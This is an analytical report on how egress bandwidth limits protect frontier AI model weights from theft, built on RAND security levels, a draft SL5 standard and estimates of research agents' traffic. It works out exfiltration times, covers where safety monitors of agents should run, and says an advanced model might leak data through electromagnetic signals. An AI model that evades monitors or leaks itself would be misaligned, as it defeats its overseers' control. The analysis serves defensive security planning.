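| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 50 GB a month from an isolated network, by any route |

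*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same classes. SL3 covers roughly the same attackers as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard but also includes insiders as senior as a leading researcher.

At SL3, an egress limit is one of three ways to let staff work with the weights without a chance to copy them. Staff can use a narrow interface that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts and returns text. They can work in a sealed room whose computers have no outside connections. Or they can run any code they like on a server that sends out very little data, which suits research that a fixed interface can't support. RAND's example limit for such a server is 400 KB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year.

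Another of RAND's SL3 examples is much looser than the 1% rule. Each approved researcher would get a quota of 1 GB of output a month, and the laboratory would allow perhaps 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. Small individual quotas add up, as separate network connections do.

At SL4, the limit covers every network connection between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. Their total bandwidth "must not exceed a certain portion of the size of the weights per year". RAND gives 5% as an example and says the right figure needs more research. It recommends enforcing the limit with hardware, such as low-capacity cables, because it doesn't trust software alone against state hackers.

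At SL5, all weights except the copies that serve users stay on a network with no outside connection. No more than 50 GB a month may leave the network, including data on disks and paper, and several people must approve each release. The storage devices that carry data out must have a capacity of no more than a hundredth of the weights' size.

The table shows how long a thief who used the whole limit would need to copy a 2 TB file.

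| Limit | Allowed per year | Time for the full file | Time for a copy 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, 1% a year | 20 GB | 100 years | 6 years |
| SL4, 5% a year | 100 GB | 20 years | 15 months |
| SL5, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 3.3 years | 2.5 months |

For a file of this size, the SL5 limit is oddly the loosest of the three. It equals 5% a year only if the weights take up 12 TB. RAND doesn't explain the difference, but a laboratory at SL5 also has to follow the SL4 rules for any network connection. The monthly SL5 limit also applies to data that several people have reviewed, so a thief would have to get many pieces of the weights past the reviewers.

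RAND expected thieves to shrink the weights they steal, so it advised developers to assume that a copy stored at 4 bits per parameter will work well. It also warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. Developers should therefore set limits as if the weights were no more than a tenth of their actual size. The 16-fold compression that researchers reported in 2026 suggests that this precaution was sensible but perhaps not quite cautious enough.

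### Why the specialists disagreed

Some specialists RAND interviewed thought that limiting output was extremely useful for preventing theft and would not interfere with legitimate work. Others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND calls this a "heated debate" and does not settle it.

Both sides could be right about the effect on legitimate work if they were considering different workloads. If a limit let 5% of the model's size leave each year, a developer could send out 100 GB a year from a 2 TB model. OpenAI's models write an estimated 1 TB of text a day, which would use up that allowance in under two and a half hours. With the best lossless compression that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the allowance would last just over two days. The limit would therefore shut down a public chatbot, but it might hardly affect a model used by fifty researchers.

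For large public services at SL5, RAND proposes tamperproof devices that store the weights and answer requests but cannot output the weights. Certificate authorities, which verify the identity of websites, protect their most important secret keys with similar hardware. RAND knew of no such device for AI models, and many design questions were still open.

Where a limit is practical, RAND treats it as one layer among many. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and warns that a strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. A laboratory needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. A cable that can't carry the weights quickly largely meets this requirement, because it slows even an undetected thief who has every password. But it does not stop someone from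 walking out with a disk.

### Two boundaries

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. The acknowledgements list senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not mean either company has agreed to adopt the standard.

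Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a laboratory to get more value from using its models for internal research than from selling access to them. The secure network therefore has no public services. This removes the customer traffic that makes a 5% limit unworkable, but traffic from staff and agents remains.

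The secure network has an outer and an inner boundary. The outer one surrounds the whole network, which can include buildings in several cities but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Data traveling between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

The inner boundary surrounds each weight enclave. Training, fine-tuning, inference and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all happen inside enclaves because they need direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave for the rest of the secure network.

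This inner limit is useful even when the outer boundary has no connections, because the wider network is harder to defend. More people work in it, it extends to distant offices, and it runs code that nobody has fully reviewed. A thief who moved the weights into it would need only one more step, such as smuggling out a disk.

The rules for code are much stricter inside the enclaves, where every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run, and nobody may write code interactively. AI agents that write and run new experiments all day could not work under these rules. Thiergart and colleagues therefore have the agents run their experiments on confined machines with few privileges, outside the enclaves but inside the secure network.

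### One agent's request

Suppose an agent has to find out why a training script for a small model keeps crashing. The strong model behind the agent runs in an enclave, while the agent's files and tools are on a confined machine in the wider network. In this design, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The confined machine sends the script and the error message into the enclave. This is incoming data, so it uses none of the limit.
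2. The strong model reasons at length and writes a correction.
3. Software in the enclave removes the reasoning and sends out only the correction. This is the only step that uses up the limit.
4. The confined machine runs the corrected script and stores the logs and results in the wider network, where they can be as large as necessary.
5. If the script crashes again, the machine sends the new error message into the enclave and the process repeats.

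None of this data crosses the outer boundary. If the agent needs a software package from the internet, staff must bring it in through a separate staging area. Filters there scan for hostile content, such as text written to manipulate an AI model, and people review what the filters flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best existing filters are not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

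Experiments on the strong model itself are more difficult. To retrain that model or examine its internal activity, the agent has to run its code in the enclave, and the code must first be tested and signed. Agents work quickly because they can write, run and fix code within minutes. They would lose much of that speed when they study the laboratory's best model.

### Sending less out of the enclave

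Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic from an enclave. The easiest is to remove the model's reasoning from its answers, as in the example. The drawback is that people and programs that monitor an agent by reading its reasoning must then do so inside the enclave.

A laboratory can also combine results before sending them. An enclave that tests a model on 10,000 questions could send out the average score and a few examples instead of every answer. Researchers would need to request more answers when the average left out something interesting.

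Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move into the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. This works well for a program that grades millions of answers during training. But the draft calls for as little software as possible inside the enclave, because every extra program gives an intruder something else to attack.

The most ambitious suggestion is for the strong model to send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the wider network then carry out. The weaker models must be good enough to do the work, and, as in the layered design of Rinberg and colleagues, the laboratory must be able to tolerate losing them. In the closest published test, Haiku gained little from ten yes-or-no answers by Opus, but a written plan contains far more information than those answers.

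### A limit without a number

The bandwidth limit depends on the assumption that "covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Covered models are those a laboratory decides need SL5 protection. Thiergart and colleagues write that if the assumption is wrong, the laboratory needs other controls, but they don't specify which.

The draft SL5 standard doesn't set a numerical limit either. Each laboratory has to choose one that makes stealing the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and the draft lists the exact figures among its open questions. The limit depends heavily on which time scale counts as acceptable.

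If a laboratory wants to protect a 2 TB model for a year from a thief who can compress it 16-fold, it must limit the enclave's total outbound data to 125 GB that year, or about 340 MB a day. If it only wants the theft of an uncompressed copy to take 122 days, the median time that spies go unnoticed, it can allow 16 GB a day, nearly 50 times as much. The draft allows both limits. Whether thousands of agents could work under either one depends on how much text each agent needs to send out.

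### Costs

Training a single model at several sites would be the hardest thing to do under these rules. Each enclave must be in one building, and Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers must move on encrypted physical media.

When two sites train the same model, they have to keep combining the changes each has calculated. In the simplest method, each set of changes has one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the weights. A connection fast enough to share the changes is also fast enough to steal the model. If a site could send out only 5% of the weights' size each year, sending 2 TB of changes once would take 20 years.

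Thiergart and colleagues suggest a way around this, which they call speculative. Sites could train a model by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of its own attempts, and exchange their changes to the model once a day on physical media. They don't report testing whether a model would learn well this way. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices, and say evidence on this could change the requirements.

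The rules would also affect daily work. Staff could not use the secure network from home, only from rooms that meet standards modelled on those for American intelligence facilities. Phones, wireless devices and video calls would be banned in these rooms. Only people with the highest clearance could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. In May 2026 Anthropic expressed doubts about building isolated networks within one to two years, which suggests that such changes are hard for a working laboratory.

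### Disks, insiders and radio signals

The draft makes disk theft easier in one way, because the laboratory would have to move complete copies of the weights between enclaves on physical media. Encryption protects a stolen disk only if the thief can't also get the key. RAND's SL5 rules are stricter, since a full copy may leave the isolated network only inside one of the proposed tamperproof devices.

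An insider may be able to get both the disk and the key. RAND asked specialists how likely different attacks were to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't steal them.

| Approach | Criminal groups and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
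|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

These figures are rough averages of opinion, and those for the first group describe its most capable members. A frontier laboratory should do better than an average company, but one that caps its network traffic and neglects personnel security would still leave a determined state an easier way in.

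Some of the specialists thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND's guidelines for SL3 let up to 100 people run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 use an isolated network with direct access, and up to 20 make copies.

Thiergart and colleagues require two people, at least one with the highest clearance, to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and call for background checks that get stricter as access increases. They acknowledge that private companies can't investigate staff as thoroughly as governments can, and that laboratories may need government help. An egress limit still helps against employees who can log in to a server but can't enter the room it's in.

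Data can also leak through the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which spies can sometimes read from a distance. Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to control these signals to send messages. They require metal shielding around the racks that run covered models, because a device that counts data on a cable would not detect this kind of leak.

### Using or sabotaging the model in place

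An intruder who can send requests to the model can train an imitation on its answers, a technique called distillation. A limit of 5% a year would let 100 GB leave from a 2 TB model, enough for about 25 billion tokens of plain text. That is far fewer than the trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model from scratch, but the intruder could choose the most useful answers.

Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. Their outer boundary helps because stolen answers would have to leave a network with no outside connections. For models that serve the public, RAND recommends software that detects and blocks distillation attempts by looking for signs such as unusual numbers of similar questions. The software has to look across all users at once, because a thief can spread the questions over many accounts.

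Sabotage needs even less outbound bandwidth, because an intruder who wants to damage a model or plant a hidden flaw in it mainly has to send data in. The rule that only signed code may run in the enclaves is a better defence against this than any egress limit.

### Secrets small enough to pass under any limit

The algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some important insights fit into a few sentences, so unlike weights, they are not protected by their size.

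Even a strict egress limit hardly slows the theft of an insight. A limit of 5% of a 2 TB file per year allows about 25 kilobits per second. At that rate, a ten-page, 30 KB technical description would take about ten seconds to send. A limit low enough to make this take a month would leave the enclave almost unable to communicate.

In some ways a stolen training insight is more valuable than stolen weights, because a better training method can improve every model the thief builds later, while weights provide only one finished model, though one that works immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have made all their own models more useful. But using such a method takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, so fewer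 attackers can benefit from insights than from weights.

The study's 20 specialists worried most about spies who get information from people. Employees can accidentally give away an idea at a conference or in casual conversation. The specialists also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. An AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also reveal a restricted technique to someone without permission to see it.

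The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. This is hard to combine with automated research. In the SL5 design, agents write and test their code in the wider network, so many of the laboratory's insights have to be outside the enclaves. The outer boundary, the guarded rooms and the background checks protect these insights, but the bandwidth limit on the enclaves does not.

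## A worked example: 30,000 research agents behind a limit

Thiergart and colleagues did not specify the enclave's limit, but figures Anthropic has published about its own agents allow a rough estimate of the traffic it would have to permit. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform alone, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September post that proposes regular public figures on how far AI is automating AI research. The calculation below assumes that all 30,000 agents work behind one egress limit protecting a 2 TB model, an arrangement Anthropic has not described.

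### How much the agents write

Press reports of the post give the number of agents but not their speed. If each agent generated 50 tokens a second around the clock, roughly the pace at which a commercial chatbot writes an answer, together they would generate 1.5 million tokens a second, or 130 billion a day. At 4 bytes per token, that is 518 GB a day, about half of what Rinberg and colleagues estimate OpenAI's models generate for customers each day.

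Several published figures suggest that 50 tokens a second is too high. Anthropic screens every action its agents take, and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* put the total at more than a billion decisions in August. With 30,000 agents working all month, each made a decision at least every 80 seconds on average. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would have written up to 4,000 tokens per decision. That is a lot for a step that is often just opening a file or running a command, though an agent may write that much reasoning before a difficult step.

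In interactive sessions, Claude also spends about 80% of the time waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. That would cut the average for those sessions to 10 tokens a second. But most of the 30,000 agents were probably not in interactive sessions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Inc. Russia puts the staff at more than 3,500. If each employee works eight hours a day, the interactive agents work about 168,000 hours a day, equivalent to 7,000 agents running around the clock. Slowing those 7,000 to 10 tokens a second would lower the total by only about a fifth.

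Spending provides a third check on the estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of its research organisation uses more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens written, 130 billion tokens a day would cost $3.2 million, or about $930 for each Anthropic employee. That falls between OpenAI's two figures, so the estimate is not absurd. However, OpenAI's figures also include the text that agents read, which can account for much of the cost.

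The true average could easily be 10 or 20 tokens a second. Using 50 overstates the traffic, which is a cautious error when checking whether the agents' text would fit under a limit.

### Traffic against the size of a stolen copy

Suppose the laboratory sets its limit at the agents' average traffic, and the thief uses all of it. The table gives the time needed to copy the full 2 TB file and a 125 GB version, which is 16 times smaller, a reduction that researchers reached with a small model. The figures for compressed text are based on 1.7 bits per token, because Rinberg and colleagues count about 17 bits to identify a token in a vocabulary of 100,000, and their best practical method made chatbot text 10 times smaller.

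| Text that crosses the boundary | Traffic per day | Copy time, 2 TB | Copy time, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, uncompressed | 518 GB | 3.9 days | 5.8 hours |
| All of it, compressed | 27.5 GB | 73 days | 4.5 days |
| 10% of it, compressed | 2.75 GB | 2 years | 45 days |
| 1% of it, compressed | 275 MB | 20 years | 15 months |

Compression alone is not enough, because a thief could take the full file in 73 days and spies stay hidden for a median of 122. If only a tenth of the text crosses the boundary, the full file is safe from a typical spy but the smaller copy is not. For the smaller copy to take 122 days to steal, the laboratory has to let no more than 3.7% of its agents' text cross.

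The 1% row happens to match RAND's example for SL4. At 275 MB a day, the agents send out 100 GB a year, which is 5% of a 2 TB file. Under this limit, each agent could send out about 43,000 tokens of text a day, or roughly 32,000 English words. That is plenty for reports and finished code, but an agent that sends out every command and draft could use it up in a few hours.

Keeping text inside is also simpler than compressing it. Compression to 1.7 bits per token reduces traffic 19-fold, but it requires two copies of a model that produce identical outputs on different machines. Keeping 95% of the text inside reduces traffic 20-fold without that requirement, so a laboratory would sensibly do this first.

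The results are sensitive to several guesses. The next table starts from the case where 10% of the text crosses in compressed form, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Traffic per day | Copy time, full file | Copy time, smaller copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 GB | 2 years | 45 days |
| 10 tokens a second per agent | 0.55 GB | 10 years | 227 days |
| 100 tokens a second per agent | 5.5 GB | 1 year | 23 days |
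| Text compresses only to 4.2 bits per token | 6.8 GB | 294 days | 18 days |
| No compression | 52 GB | 39 days | 2.4 days |
| Weights of 1 TB | 2.75 GB | 1 year | 23 days |
| Weights of 10 TB | 2.75 GB | 10 years | 227 days |
| Thief's copy only 4 times smaller | 2.75 GB | 2 years | 182 days |

Mistral-7B achieved 4.2 bits on code without an add-on, and that figure may be more accurate than 1.7 for unusual research code. The size of the model matters as much as the speed of the agents. A laboratory with a 10 TB model and slow agents could let a tenth of the text cross and still be safe for about three years, whereas one with a 1 TB model and fast agents would lose the smaller copy in 11 days.

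### One coding task under two designs

The share of text that has to cross the boundary depends mainly on where the agents' tools are. A wide boundary encloses the model, the tools, the code and the test machines, and only finished work leaves. A narrow boundary, like that of the SL5 weight enclave, encloses little besides the model, and everything the agents do happens outside it.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a data-loading program sometimes drops records. The agent works for an hour at 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 tokens in total. It takes 45 actions, one every 80 seconds, in line with Anthropic's count. It opens the program and its tests, runs the tests, reads a long log, forms a theory and edits the code, but the tests fail again. After several rounds it discovers that two processes are writing to the same file, fixes the problem, and writes a short explanation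 for the researcher. The token counts in the table are illustrative.

| Text | Tokens | Leaves a wide boundary | Leaves a narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 152,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool calls (45 commands, searches and requests for files) | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Code edits, including failed attempts | 18,000 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Files and test logs that the agent reads | 400,000 | 0 | 0 (incoming) |
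| Final change to the program | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 (already outside) |
| Part of the test log, for the reviewer | 600 | 600 | 0 (already outside) |
| Explanation for the researcher | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total leaving | | 3,600 | 28,000 |

About 2% of the agent's text leaves the wide boundary and 16% leaves the narrow one. If all 30,000 agents worked like this, the wide boundary would let out 0.55 GB a day after compression, and stealing the smaller copy at that rate would take 227 days. The narrow boundary would let out 4.3 GB a day, and the theft would take 29 days. The test logs are the largest item, but they add nothing to the outgoing data in either design because they stay inside the wide boundary and enter the narrow one as incoming data.

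The guess about writing speed hardly affects traffic across the narrow boundary, because the agents' reasoning never crosses it. The traffic depends on the number of actions and the amount of text in each. In the example, an action sends out about 600 tokens of commands and code, so a billion actions a month would produce about 4 GB a day whether the agents write 10 tokens a second or 50. At the slower speed, they would reason less before each action but send out the same amount.

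The laboratory can reduce this traffic by changing the tools. An agent that corrects one line of a file needs to send only the new line and its position. A tool that runs the tests automatically after every edit saves a command each time. A 200-token command compresses to about 43 bytes, and addressing information would roughly double that. Together the agents take about 370 actions a second, so a gateway that waited a tenth of a second could put about 37 of them into one packet and make this overhead negligible.

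The wide boundary puts the agents' unreviewed programs on the same side of the limit as the weights, which Thiergart and colleagues wanted to avoid. A laboratory can also use both boundaries, each with its own limit. A thief sending the smaller copy over the network would need 29 days to get it out of the enclave and 227 days to get it past the outer boundary. The two transfers can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time. If the thief can instead carry a disk out of the outer area, only the 29 days count, and physical security at the exits matters more than the outer bandwidth limit.

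On 7 August 2026, OpenAI began requiring its strongest model, Astra, to run in higher-security research environments. In the following week, the share of computing power going to Astra-class experiments in reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved much of the work to other models, whose allocation rose 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. OpenAI did not say whether the new environments capped outgoing data, and one week of data mostly reflects the disruption of moving. But the episode shows that much of a laboratory's work can run on models it protects less strictly. Agents doing that work would not use up the strongest model's egress limit.

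### What people and monitors need to see

Under the wide boundary, most of the text that leaves is for people, and people read slowly. If 3,500 employees each read agents' output for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, they would read about 560 million tokens a day, or 0.4% of what the agents write. Employees must actually read far less than this. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

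Finished code adds to this. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024 (Kwa, 2026). The absolute amount is not public, but it is probably small next to the agents' total output. Even if 2,000 technical employees each merged 10,000 lines a day, which is implausibly high, the code would come to about 200 million tokens, or 0.15% of the total. A laboratory with a wide boundary could therefore plausibly keep the share of output that leaves below 1%. The estimate for the coding task was 2% because it assumed that every hour of agent work produces a change and a report that somebody outside needs.

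Monitoring programs read much more than people do. Mint reports that Anthropic runs an online monitor that checks actions before they happen and an offline one that studies them afterwards. The offline system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. If each transcript is as long as the coding task, the place where each stage runs makes an enormous difference:

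- An offline monitor outside the boundary needs every transcript, which brings back the 27.5 GB a day of the second row of the first table.
- A monitor inside that sends only the flagged transcripts to reviewing software outside lets out about 2% of the agents' text, or 550 MB a day.
- If all the automated review happens inside and only the 50 transcripts leave, they take up about 2 MB a week.

Running the monitors inside the enclave is best for the egress limit, but an intruder who takes over the enclave may be able to tamper with them. The laboratory would therefore want to run them on separate machines with separate administrators.

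### Traffic that is not text

The agents' text may be the easiest traffic to keep under a limit. Several other kinds are as large as the weights or larger, and leaving any one of them out of the plan would make the calculation above meaningless.

Servers continually report their temperature, load and errors to a central system, and this traffic is easy to overlook. If 10,000 servers each send 1 KB a second, they produce 864 GB a day, more than all the agents' text before compression. The laboratory can keep the central system inside the boundary and send out a short daily summary plus any alarms.

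Checkpoints are copies of a model that a laboratory saves during training so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. They usually include extra numbers used in training for each parameter, so one checkpoint can be several times larger than the finished weights. The laboratory can store and test them inside the enclave, but backups for another building have to travel on encrypted disks. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished model, so these disks need the same protection.

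Training across sites is much harder to fit under the limit. Even the draft's speculative scheme of exchanging changes once a day would send about 2 TB a day out of each site, over 7,000 times the 275 MB that the agents would send at 1%. A laboratory could train each model in one building, which restricts the model's size to what that building can power. It could also send disks daily and accept slower learning. If it joins two enclaves with a fast cable, they effectively become one enclave with two buildings to guard.

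Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. For a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, at 16 bits each, activations take up 2 MB per token. A study of one million tokens, less than a dozen novels, would generate as much data as the weights, so researchers would have to run the analysis inside the enclave and take out only charts, statistics and short examples. To avoid signing every new analysis program, a laboratory might approve one general tool and let researchers change its settings but not its code. Even an approved program can leak data through a chart or table, so its output needs a quota as well.

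Remote-desktop software is a problem if staff outside the boundary use it to control computers inside. It sends video of the screen, and at 5 Mbit/s one person would receive 18 GB in an eight-hour day. A hundred people would receive 1.8 TB, almost the size of the full weights. The laboratory can send only text and let each researcher's own computer draw the screen, or put the screens in guarded rooms inside the boundary. A display cable carries about 3 Gbit/s when it sends uncompressed high-definition video at 60 frames a second, so a thief who replaced a monitor with a recording device could collect 2 TB in an hour and a half.

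Smaller models for customers may be the most awkward case, because they have to leave the enclave. A laboratory may train a 500 GB model in the same enclave as its strongest one, and sending it to public servers at 2.75 GB a day would take six months. The laboratory could ship it on encrypted disks instead, but a thief inside the enclave could put something else on them. Checking the file's size would not help, since the 125 GB copy of the strongest model would fit inside a 500 GB file. The laboratory could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model on a separate machine and release only a file that matches it exactly. It would also have to check that nobody had altered the model before approval.

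Once a laboratory serves a strong model to customers, a thief can try to steal it from the public servers, which the agents' limit doesn't protect. The limit is most useful for models that a laboratory keeps internal. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Each model would be worth stealing on its own. If all three sit behind the same boundary, the laboratory should base the limit on the smallest one it needs to protect.

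### Busy hours

The calculations use daily averages, but agents do not work evenly through the week. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports a finding by economists at Ramp, which issues company payment cards, that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends. Sunday accounted for 6.3% of weekly tokens in the third quarter of 2026, against 14.3% if use were even. Sunday's share had been 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025, so use became less even while agents improved.

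If Saturday's traffic is similar to Sunday's, each weekday has about 17.5% of the week's traffic. If all of that day's traffic falls within ten working hours, the traffic in those hours is about three times the weekly average. Ramp's customers are ordinary companies, and a laboratory's agents probably work more evenly, particularly if most run unattended, so three times the average is a reasonable upper estimate for planning.

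If 10% of the text crosses, the average is 2.75 GB a day. A cable with exactly that capacity would build up a backlog during working hours and clear it at weekends. By Friday evening, about 4.7 GB would be waiting, and a file sent then would arrive on Sunday morning. An agent that needs the result of each command before continuing could not work with such delays.

A cable three times as fast would remove the delay but also make theft easier. It could carry 8.3 GB a day, and legitimate traffic would leave two-thirds of that unused. A thief using only the idle capacity could extract the 125 GB copy in 23 days without slowing anyone's work.

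A weekly budget handles bursts better. The laboratory installs the faster cable, and a counting device lets through up to 19 GB a week at any speed the cable allows. If the budget has 10% to spare, a thief can take only about 2 GB a week without using up the budget early and stopping the agents, so stealing the smaller copy takes 15 months. An intruder who disables the counting device still needs 15 days to send the data through the cable.

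The laboratory can also smooth its traffic by holding less urgent text until night. Commands have to leave at once, but reports, finished code and log extracts can usually wait. Under the narrow boundary in the example above, about a third of the outgoing text is commands and most of the rest is code edits that need immediate testing, so the laboratory can postpone little. Under the wide boundary, almost everything can wait a few hours.

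### When agents multiply faster than weights grow

A limit that works for 30,000 agents may not work a year later. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents at Anthropic passed employees in total hours worked in March 2026 and were working six times as many hours as employees by August. In the research organisations, the ratio was 19 to 1. Sixfold growth in five months means doubling about every two months, which would multiply the agents' work by 64 in a year.

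Weight files grow much more slowly, by about 50% in the roughly one year between Kimi K2 and K3. If the limit has to rise with the agents' traffic, the copy time shrinks by the difference between the two growth rates. The table starts from the case where 1% of the text crosses and the smaller copy takes 15 months, and assumes the weights grow 50% a year.

| Yearly growth in agents' text | Copy time after one year | After two years |
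|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 months | 15 months |
| 4 times | 170 days | 64 days |
| 10 times | 68 days | 10 days |
| 64 times | 11 days | 6 hours |

Growth of 64 times a year will probably not last, because agents need chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. To run 64 times as many agents, a laboratory would need 64 times as much computing power, unless each agent came to use much less. But even fourfold annual growth would bring the copy time below the median for spies within two years.

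To keep the copy time constant, the laboratory has to reduce the share of text that crosses the boundary as fast as the total amount of text grows. This should be easier with a wide boundary, because people's reading time limits much of the traffic there and the number of employees grows slowly. Inc. Russia reports that employees already use 22% of their interactive sessions to manage agents, up from 10%. Tools that summarise agents' work would reduce the outgoing text further if they ran inside the boundary. With a narrow boundary, every new agent sends out its own commands and code, so traffic rises in proportion to the number of agents.

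Dividing the agents among ten enclaves of 3,000 would also mean that a thief who broke into only one needed ten times as long to copy the weights, but the laboratory would have ten copies to guard.
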